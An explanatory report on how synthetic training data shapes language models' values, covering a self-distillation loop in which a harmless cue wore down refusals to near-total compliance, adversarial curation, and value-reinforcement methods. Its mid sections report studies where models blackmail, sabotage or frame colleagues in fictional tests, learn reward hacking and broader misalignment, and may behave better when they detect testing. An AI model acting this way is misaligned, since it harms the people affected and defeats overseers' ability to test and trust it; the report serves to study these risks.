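The researchers trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, first on example answers and then on preference judgements. The first stage largely set the models' opinions, often very early. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of model-generated instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15.

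These shifts match the training data. About 72% of the immigration examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold a view on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues contrast synthetic Alpaca with WildChat's real conversations, but a model wrote the answers in both. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5, which tended to stay neutral on such questions. The comparison shows that training on different model-written answers produces different opinions. It can't show whether human-written answers would have changed the models more or less, because the study didn't include any.

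Preference training usually changed opinions less. The researchers tried three common algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO, on two public datasets and describe the drift as minimal. With one of the datasets, that description is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but less fair for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both increases are larger than the rise in support for immigration after training on Alpaca.

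The researchers' explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a larger Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, support for immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO, by 0.15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO. PPO probably had no effect because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

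A developer can therefore change a model's opinions at either stage, but is more likely to do so by accident at the first. NVIDIA's 1.3 million chat conversations from GLM-5 could have this effect, although nobody has published a test.

### How a harmless cue can wear down refusals

The most striking result comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), a study of repeated self-distillation in two open-weight models, Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, using 20 harmful prompts. The extra context that self-distillation needs was a fixed cue, such as the word "Excellent" or the sentence "I like Owls". The models' first answers were all refusals or otherwise safe, so a teacher's opinions can't explain the result.

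Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer to one of the 20 prompts.
2. For every position in that answer, the software calculates the model's probabilities for the next token with the cue and without it.
3. Training adjusts the model slightly, so that its probabilities without the cue move towards its probabilities with the cue.
4. The adjusted model becomes both teacher and student for the next prompt.

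In the notation of the earlier distillation loss, *q* now stands for the probabilities with the cue and *p* for those without it. The researchers used two versions of the loss, averaged over answers:

$$L_{\text{off}} = \sum_t D(q_t \,\|\, p_t) \qquad L_{\text{on}} = \sum_t D(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

In the off-policy version, the model sees the cue before it writes the answer. In the on-policy version, it writes the answer first and then sees the cue as if it were feedback. Both versions hold *q* fixed during each adjustment, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the cue.

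The researchers measured compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that doesn't include the 20 training prompts. After off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3. On-policy training with the same cue raised it to between 47% and 57%, and the owl cue raised it to 73% in Qwen3. The models' scores on school mathematics and following instructions did not fall, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

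When the researchers added the cues to the original models' prompts, compliance stayed about the same or fell, so the cues did not work by asking for compliance. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control, and training with it did not raise compliance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where safety training has much of its effect, and that the loop compounds this change. For example, suppose an answer has a 1% chance of opening with something other than a refusal, and the cue raises the odds of this by a tenth. A student that perfectly copies a fixed teacher reaches 1.1% and stops there. If each student becomes the next teacher, and the cue has the same effect every time, the chance passes 50% after 49 rounds.

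Two further experiments support this account. Compliance did not rise when the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout, or when they fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way on the 20 safe answers. The harm therefore came from repeatedly updating the teacher, not from anything in the first set of answers. This also distinguishes the effect from subliminal learning, which needs a teacher that already has the trait.

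### Other prompts, other feedback and larger models

In a more realistic version, a smaller Qwen model played a friendly user. In on-policy training this user praised each answer, and in off-policy training it stated a preference beforehand, such as for clear explanations. It was told to accept refusals and never push for an exception. The table shows Qwen3 14B's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench, which started at 31%, after several versions of the training.

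| Training prompts | Extra context | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful | "Excellent" | 97% | 47% to 57% (range for both models) |
| 20 harmful | Friendly simulated user | Up to 64% | Up to 55% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | "Excellent" | 72% | 14% |
| Specially selected harmless | "Excellent" | 83% | 53% |

The on-policy simulated user had to respond positively to every answer, so once the model began to comply with harmful requests, the user praised that too. This praise may help explain the later harmful answers, but the first ones need another explanation, since at the start the user had only refusals and safe answers to praise.

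Larger models changed more. When the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters off-policy with "Excellent", compliance fell slightly in the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest. They suggest that a cue shifts a larger model's probabilities more, which gives the loop more to amplify. Leading commercial models are larger still, but their safety training differs, so the trend may not extend to them.

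The last row of the table needs the most careful reading because the researchers selected its prompts to cause misalignment. In preliminary trials, randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause it. So the researchers used one of their already misaligned models to estimate which harmless prompts would push the original model towards unsafe answers, then trained on the highest-scoring ones. A developer is unlikely to assemble such a set by chance.

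One of their results weakens that reassurance. They also trained both models on the 20 harmless prompts with the lowest scores, which should have been the safest. Compliance fell in Qwen3, but in Phi-4 it rose from 26% to 55% with off-policy training and to 47% with on-policy training. Harmless prompts may therefore be risky for some models even when nobody has selected them to do damage.

The main figures describe each model near its worst. The researchers tested versions saved throughout training and discarded any that produced nonsense in more than 5% of answers. From the rest, they reported the one with the highest combined score on samples from SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, a second test of harmful compliance. Stopping training earlier might have led to a much smaller effect, and continuing for long enough would have made the model produce nonsense.

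A high compliance rate also doesn't mean that every answer would help a malicious person. SORRY-Bench measures how often a model complies, while StrongREJECT scores how harmful its answers are. After off-policy training on the selected harmless prompts, Qwen3 complied with 83% of SORRY-Bench questions, but its StrongREJECT score was only 24%, up from about 11%. The study did not test whether the models' opinions or choices in dilemmas had also changed.

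### When people choose which outputs to keep

Repeated curation can change a model's values even if every choice is sincere. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analyse this using a standard model of choice, in which *r*(*x*) is how much users like an output *x*. If users choose from many candidates and the next model trains only on their choices, the probability of each output changes as follows:

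$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The denominator averages the exponential over the current model's outputs, so outputs that users like more than average become more common. A moral position can spread the same way as the confident tone that a judge model slightly favoured. If a fifth of answers take the position at first, and users are 1.5 times as likely to choose one that does, about 94% of answers would take it after ten rounds. The model's answers would then make a mild preference among users look like near-unanimous agreement.

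*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes countering this loss of variety by alternating between conflicting preferences from one round to the next, and argues that mixing in real data only partly restores variety.

Some users may also choose dishonestly. Wei and Zhang consider a company that pays people to select bad outputs on a rival's service, so that the rival's next model learns the wrong preferences. If the dishonest choices tend to agree with honest users' preferences, the model is still guaranteed to come to match those preferences. This is no longer guaranteed if the two conflict, even when real data is added.

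If a quarter of users in the example of the moral position were dishonest and favoured answers without the position by four to one, it would settle at half of all answers instead of approaching 100%. This is because a small group with strong preferences can cancel out a larger group with mild ones.

Curation can backfire even when everyone is honest. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that train on each other's outputs as well as on real data. They find that adding human-curated data for one model can make either model less aligned with its users' preferences.

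In an invented example, each round of curation makes a model 1 unit more helpful but 1 unit less cautious, and half of the accumulated loss of caution persists into the next round. A second model learns from the first model's less cautious answers and returns data that lowers the first model's helpfulness by 0.8 units for every unit of caution lost. Caution eventually settles at −2, and helpfulness settles at 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is worse than without any curation.

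Zhang and colleagues give a worked example in which curation harms the model that receives it, but the two models in it would never stabilize under repeated training, because each full exchange between them multiplies one kind of disturbance by about 1.6. Their numerical tests are more convincing. More curation for the first model improved both models when they influenced each other weakly, but it harmed the second when the influence was strong, while still improving the first. Their other experiments used image generators and very small language models, so the size of the effect in commercial systems is unknown.

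### Comparing one model generation with the next

If synthetic data changes values, the change might show up across successive commercial models. Kaplan reports that Naser (2026), in *Technology in Society*, traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan also describes ChatGPT-5 being tested twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

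Studies like these can show that a product changed, but not that synthetic data caused the change, because developers usually change many other things between releases, including the model's size, its human-written data, its safety training and the instructions it receives before each conversation. Some of the changes in values are also deliberate, so they don't count as drift.

Differences in capability also complicate comparisons between model generations. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a theory from moral psychology to compare many models with a representative sample of people. The models differed from one another and from the people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Newer models are usually more capable and often train on more synthetic data, so comparing generations would not separate any effect of synthetic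 data from that of capability.

To isolate the effect, a developer would need to train two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, one with answers written by people and the other with answers written by a model, and then repeat the process for several generations. Gupte and colleagues made a similar comparison of how well models predict text, but no published study appears to have compared values this way in a large model.

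### Whether drift is unavoidable

The strongest claim about value drift is that it follows inevitably as models train on less human text. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, sets out a toy model of this argument. At each step, a share α of the training data is human and the rest comes from the current model:

$$D_t = \alpha_t D^{(H)} + (1-\alpha_t) D^{(S)}_t$$

Here *D*⁽ᴴ⁾ is the human data and *D*⁽ˢ⁾ the synthetic data. The model trained on this mixture generates the synthetic data for the next step. Campedelli assumes that α falls over time and measures the distance δ between the model's behaviour and typical human behaviour. Campedelli concludes that δ grows, and that this drift is "unavoidable" unless synthetic data perfectly mimics human data.

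Campedelli introduces the growth of δ as a "central hypothesis" and does not derive it from the rest of the model, so the equations do not prove it. Imperfect synthetic data does make some distance from human behaviour likely, but a model trained only on human text is also an imperfect copy of people. Even if there is some distance, it need not keep growing.

A simpler version shows what the conclusion depends on. Let *x* be the distance from human behaviour, and suppose that every round of training adds the same error *c*:

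$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + c$$

If the human share α stays fixed, the distance *x* levels off at *c*/α, where *c* is the error from a single round. The final distance is twice that error with half human data and ten times that error with a tenth. The distance grows without limit only if the human share falls to zero. Drift therefore continues only if developers let human data dwindle to almost nothing, which Campedelli assumes. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is far from that point, with a little under half of its pretraining data labelled synthetic.

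Campedelli's model also leaves out curation, the testing of outputs and removal of bad ones, and treats human behaviour as fixed. People's values change, so a language model that perfectly preserved the values in old human text would match the views of living people less and less over time. Some newly generated data might keep it closer to them.

More detailed analyses also find that models can stabilize. Zhang and colleagues prove that two interacting models reach a stable point if there is enough real data. At that point, their alignment differs from that of models trained only on real data by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data. The proof assumes that each model has a single best setting for its parameters, which is generally not true of large neural networks.

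Even if a group of models stabilizes, it could settle on values that none of the developers chose. In Wei and colleagues' analysis of networks of models, the models generally stop changing at a different point from the one each would have reached on its own real data.

The self-distillation experiments are a useful test of whether a lack of human text is enough to make models unsafe, because every update used only the model's own answers. If it were enough, the control cue should have raised compliance too. It didn't, while "Excellent" raised it to more than 90%. The models had equally little human text in both cases, so the difference came from the cue.

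## Can synthetic data be used to keep a model's values stable?

Synthetic data can move a model's behaviour a long way towards values its developers chose, but later training can move it back. The evidence therefore better supports using value reinforcement, Thakur and Hausenloy's proposed remedy for drift, to set a model's values than to keep them stable.

The argument for using synthetic data is that developers can decide what it covers, include situations nobody has written about, and explain why one action is better than another. By contrast, nobody wrote web text to teach a model how to behave, and many of its stories about AI feature machines that turn on people.

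Thakur and Hausenloy divide the work into four steps. Suppose a developer wants a model to admit uncertainty when it gives medical advice.

1. **Define the target values.** The developer works with ethicists, doctors and other stakeholders to turn "admit uncertainty" into guidelines, such as when to send a user to a doctor.
2. **Collect seed examples.** People assemble a small set of conversations that handle uncertainty well.
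3. **Generate.** A language model writes thousands more like them. Reinforcement learning can reward it for following the guidelines.
4. **Check and repeat.** The developer discards or corrects answers that stray, such as one with so many caveats that it is useless, then retrains and starts again.

The last step is the hardest to do at scale, because the checker is usually another model.

### Constitutional AI

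The first large example predates the proposal. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a model's. They used models of up to 52 billion parameters and drew up a list of roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. When told to criticise its answer, the model responded that using the app would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to revise the answer, it advised against getting into the wifi. The researchers repeated this cycle with randomly chosen principles and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

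The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a model picked the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers scored higher. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human judgements of harm. Part of that advantage may come from a change in instructions. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, while the new ones were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The experiment also didn't test whether the chatbot's values would stay stable during further training.

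### What developers do now

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude of over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Unlike the previous version, which listed separate principles, it explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic expects a model that has learned the reasons to cope better with situations no rule anticipated. Claude uses the document to generate training data for future models, including material that teaches the constitution's content, conversations where it might apply, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers.

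In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach. They generated realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one trained with the same computing power but without the new data. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in other fields.

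McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, started with a short list of traits they wanted Google's Gemini 3 Flash to have. They found that fine-tuning on chats instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training examples.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can also try to set values before a model learns to chat. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic articles, lecture transcripts and story passages in which an AI faces a tempting choice, such as whether to avoid being shut down. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

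The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Training data | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
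| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight overall preference for good behaviour, and the documents about bad behaviour left it close to chance. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect.

That difference survived fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on good examples averaged about 4 points lower on seven tests of general ability. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

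However, the test closely resembled the training material. Each covered question had about 2,800 documents describing good behaviour in similar scenarios, and the other questions had the same two-option format and similar themes. Stories that included a kind AI, such as a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, were much less effective. The documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

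### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, tested larger models in more realistic situations. It used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of Claude resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%.

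The researchers then generated new examples using added instructions that told Claude to think carefully about its role and to act openly, and they removed these instructions before training. The new answers explained why the harmful action would be wrong, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. This method resembles the self-distillation that weakened refusals in Phi-4 and Qwen3, but the researchers trained on a fixed set of answers instead of using each updated model to generate training data for the next.

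Increasing this dataset from about 30 million to 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%. The researchers achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user, not Claude, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. They generated these conversations in much the same way as Thakur and Hausenloy propose. They started from a section of the constitution, generated dilemmas and answers, and had Claude rewrite each answer to fit that section better. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit depended on it.

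Training on a large set of synthetic documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI, also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one version of the test. Tice and colleagues had little success with stories, perhaps because their models were much smaller or because their stories devoted more words to plot, while Anthropic's often narrate a character's reasons for acting well.

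Kutasov and colleagues also show that a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone during the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

### Whether the values survive later training

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. A harder test uses later training that is neutral towards such behaviour or works against it.

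OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model about the size of o4-mini was trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. After this later training, documents about good behaviour still improved the model's answers to Tice and colleagues' questions, though by less than in the original study. In realistic chats, documents about good and bad behaviour generally helped about equally. When the model acted as an agent, neither set made a clear difference on average. OpenAI suggests that both sets may simply have made the topic of good conduct more prominent to the model.

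Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the effect of later training that pushes against the values a model has been taught. They invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. A model with about 110 billion parameters first trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

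The 2% figure makes the charter training look more fragile than it was. The other 98% of the examples fitted both approaches, so every example that could distinguish them favoured low cost. A real training set would probably contain examples favouring each. However, a mix in which 10% of the examples favoured each approach also weakened what the documents had taught.

The charter documents also did little for rules that the later examples never demonstrated. Adherence to these rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. This is a serious limitation because developers can't demonstrate every situation a model will face.

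Jagadeesh and colleagues report more durable results. Their model was harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, and training on bad medical advice did less to worsen its behaviour in other fields. But the comparison model in the medical test had received no reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the synthetic conversations.

### When stated values and conduct differ

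A model can express support for a value and still act against it. After the 164 examples, the model Baines and colleagues tested discussed and supported the charter about as often as before. In a related test using reinforcement learning, another model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a more harmful mismatch. Models that learn reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can become misaligned more broadly. To try to prevent this, the researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat on rigged coding problems, it scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models that had learned to cheat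 without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A short instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create new associations more easily than they can override old ones.

In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, stated values were a better guide to behavior, and models that answered questions about the constitution well also tended to blackmail less. Even in Claude Opus 4.5, though, there was a gap between answers to "what does Claude think" and answers to "what do you think". Questions about values are a useful first check, but developers also need to test behavior, especially after training that might reward other behavior.

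### Flaws in the teacher and ambiguity in the data

A model used to generate or select training data can pass on its poor judgement. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected examples with the preference model Anthropic was then using to train Claude than when they selected for resisting temptation. They believe this preference model was poor at judging behaviour in such situations. Subliminal learning is a further risk, because Claude models often write data for other Claude models.

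*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines what happens when models with known flaws are trained to be more consistent with their own answers. On average, reward hacking fell by 9.1 percentage points, but sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose by 4.2 points. Results varied so much between runs that neither average reliably predicts the effect on a single model.

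Developers can reduce the risk by choosing the teacher model carefully. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice conversations because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave. Synthetic data can also correct a known flaw. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which generated examples made models less sycophantic on new prompts. Neither approach helps much with flaws that developers haven't noticed.

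Liu and colleagues also warn that synthetic data "might cause ambiguity in AI alignment", partly because it can make a model's decisions harder to interpret. If a model trained with a constitution gives a bad answer, the fault could lie in the principle, the teacher's interpretation of it or what the student learned. Developers can narrow down the cause by removing one step at a time, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the rewriting. Mixing in real data would give them human judgements to compare with the teacher's.

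Another objection is that a capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated and trust its developers less. A reply in the online discussion *Alignment pretraining could backfire* is that developers can tell the model the stories are synthetic. The reply cites a 2025 study in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well this kind of training worked, though this finding may not hold for more capable models.

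### Who chooses the values

Value reinforcement gives whoever writes the guidelines a great deal of influence, and so far companies have mostly written them. Bai and colleagues acknowledged choosing their principles in "a fairly ad hoc" way and wanted a larger set of stakeholders to revise them. For the 2026 constitution, Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, but still decided what the document would say. Jagadeesh and colleagues also selected their own traits, although they believe society should deliberate on which values AI systems ultimately embody. A company's choices can spread beyond its own products when other developers train on its models' outputs.

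Bai and colleagues reply that developers can't avoid choosing principles, even if they leave them unstated. People can read and criticise ten written principles, while nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of private human judgements. Publication also helps users distinguish intended behaviour from mistakes. But this benefit depends on the company publishing the principles it uses. Willison describes how, before Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a user extracted its text from Opus 4.5 and an Anthropic employee confirmed that the company had used it in training. The constitution also doesn't fully fit some of Anthropic's specialised models.

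Other people can use the same methods. Anthropic lets anyone reuse its constitution, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests whether synthetic documents can make models more considerate of animals. This could lead to models with a wider range of values, but Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with harmful aims could use such techniques too.

### How the evidence compares with the evidence for drift

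There is stronger evidence that developers can deliberately improve a model's conduct with synthetic data than that ordinary use of synthetic data makes models dangerous. Several teams have found improvements, some in models with far more than 14 billion parameters, and Anthropic has used its methods in every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5. Those releases also included other changes, so the experiments are better evidence that the methods work than the releases are. The most alarming drift result, the collapse of refusals in Phi-4 and Qwen3, came from an unusual training loop, and its headline figures were measured when the models were near their worst.

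The evidence that synthetic data keeps values stable is much weaker. In both lines of research, a small amount of later training (about a hundred updates for refusals and 164 examples for the charter) undid much of what came before. No published study appears to have trained a model on the reasons for good behaviour and then put it through the loop that wore down refusals.

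## Can outsiders find out what a model was trained on, and which controls would work?

Outsiders can usually learn that a developer used synthetic data, and sometimes which models generated it. They can rarely learn how much the developer used, what prompts produced it or what the developer threw away. Technical tests and current laws fill few of these gaps. Overseers therefore have to rely heavily on testing the finished model, which can miss faults that nobody thought to look for.

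### What an overseer would need to know

The experiments on poisoning, hidden traits and bias suggest five facts that a regulator, buyer or auditor would want:

- **The generating model and its version.** Hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base, and a fault may affect only one version of a teacher.
- **The prompts.** A teacher with a bias about one subject produces few tainted examples if hardly anyone asks about that subject.
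- **The filters and judges.** A majority vote can remove minority answers, and a judge model can favour a style.
- **The share of synthetic data.** Rare cases survive better when developers keep plenty of original data.
- **Earlier teachers.** The generating model may itself have learned from another model's outputs.

*The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* (Momha, 2026) would add the assumptions built into the generator, the dataset's known limitations, and a version history. A hospital buying a diagnostic model might not read all of this, but its auditor could use it to decide what to test.

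### Dataset records

A developer's own records can show things that no test can, such as how many examples the filters rejected, but outsiders have to trust the developer. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, helps a little because it changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor can use it to confirm that a dataset matches the one the developer recorded, but not that the developer trained on all of it, or on nothing else. On-policy distillation may not produce a finished file to fingerprint.

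A company's records also cover only what the company knows. NVIDIA can record that GLM-5 generated its chat conversations, but it depends on Zhipu to find out what GLM-5 was trained on.

### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds as a model writes. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and the software makes green tokens slightly more likely. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, someone with the key can count the green tokens *G* in a text of *T* tokens and calculate

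$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has a *z* of 4.2, which about one unmarked text in 90,000 would reach by chance. If someone rewords the text and the count falls to 110, *z* falls to 1.4, which about one unmarked text in 13 would reach.

The EU's watermarking duty has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The duty is hard to enforce for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can run these models without watermarking software, and can fine-tune them to remove watermarks built into the weights. Zhipu, under its name Z.ai, helped write that framework.

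A watermark in a teacher model's output can also help identify the teacher, because students trained on that output pick up the pattern. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected the pattern in an open-weight student when only 5% of its training text was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. But the test works only if the teacher's output was watermarked and the tester has the key, so it is more useful to a company that suspects copying than to a buyer who wants to know where a model came from.

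### Detectors of generated text

Detectors look for signs of machine writing without a key. Their error rates matter most when generated text is scarce. In 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and it withdrew the tool within months. If an auditor had run it on a million documents, 100,000 of them written by a model, it would have flagged 26,000 of those and 81,000 human ones, so about three-quarters of the flags would have been wrong.

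Later detectors perform better, but errors can also affect some writers more than others. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, tested seven detectors on human-written essays from an English-language exam. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of the essays as AI-generated. A developer who used such a detector to filter synthetic text out of a dataset would also remove much of the writing by non-native English speakers.

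Even a perfect detector of model-written text would not identify which model wrote it, and an auditor would need the training data to run the detector.

### Tests for a particular teacher

Asking a model who made it is a poor test. The web contains many chatbot transcripts, so a model may call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never used ChatGPT to generate training data.

Another approach, membership inference, tests whether a model trained on a particular text, usually by checking whether the model predicts that text unusually well. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Synthetic data makes the results harder to interpret, because a student model that has learned its teacher's style will probably also predict teacher-written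 texts it never trained on unusually well.

Investigators can sometimes show that one open-weight model is a fine-tuned copy of another by comparing their parameters. This doesn't work when a model was trained on another model's outputs but built on a different base model, because the two share no parameters. The most detailed public evidence of unauthorised distillation therefore comes from Anthropic's account records, not from examining the accused companies' models.

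The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models among its priorities for open-weight safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

### Examining the trained model

Outsiders can test a model's behaviour without relying on its developer to be honest about the training data, and such tests measure the harm itself. But a test covers only the kinds of prompt it includes. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen prompts without showing a fault, the tester can be 95% confident that the fault appears in fewer than about 0.1% of answers to similar prompts. The model could still have a backdoor whose trigger was not among the prompts tested.

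Test results also depend on the context in which a model is prompted. One student model with a hidden preference for wolves seemed almost normal without the system prompt used in its training. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, since it may then behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

Someone with access to a model's parameters can examine it more closely, for example by using Amjith and colleagues' method of identifying traits from weight changes. A buyer who can only send requests to a commercial service could not use this method.

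### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a separate section for synthetic data. The provider must state whether it created or commissioned synthetic data to train the model, and whether the data was text, images, audio or video. It must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, and link to their summaries where available. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must give more general information.

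The section covers distillation and AI feedback, so it includes models that only judged answers. It doesn't cover using AI to "clean or enrich data", and it is unclear whether rewording a web page falls under that exception. This could matter a great deal, because most of the synthetic data for Arcee AI's Trinity Large was reworded web text.

Synthetic datasets that anyone can download belong in a different section, where the provider must name large public datasets but not the models that generated them.

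The links between summaries could help an overseer trace a chain of teachers. Tracing fails if a teacher is an internal model or was never sold in the EU, and models released there before 2 August 2025 need no summary until August 2027. A developer that copied a model without permission also has a reason not to name it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what the template produces. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators but doesn't link to their summaries. It also mentions specialised internal and third-party models without naming them. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in total, the highest of three ranges, but doesn't give the synthetic share, which the Commission does not require. By contrast, NVIDIA's voluntary documentation for Nemotron 3 Ultra gives token counts for each category of data.

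OpenAI's summary also names no websites, only types of website, although the Commission asks for the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them.

The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request corrections, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

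The AI Office can also see more than the public. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation on where their training data came from and how they filtered it, and to give it to the Office on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Many popular teacher models are open-weight, so the exemption may cover some of the models whose origins matter most.

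### What California requires

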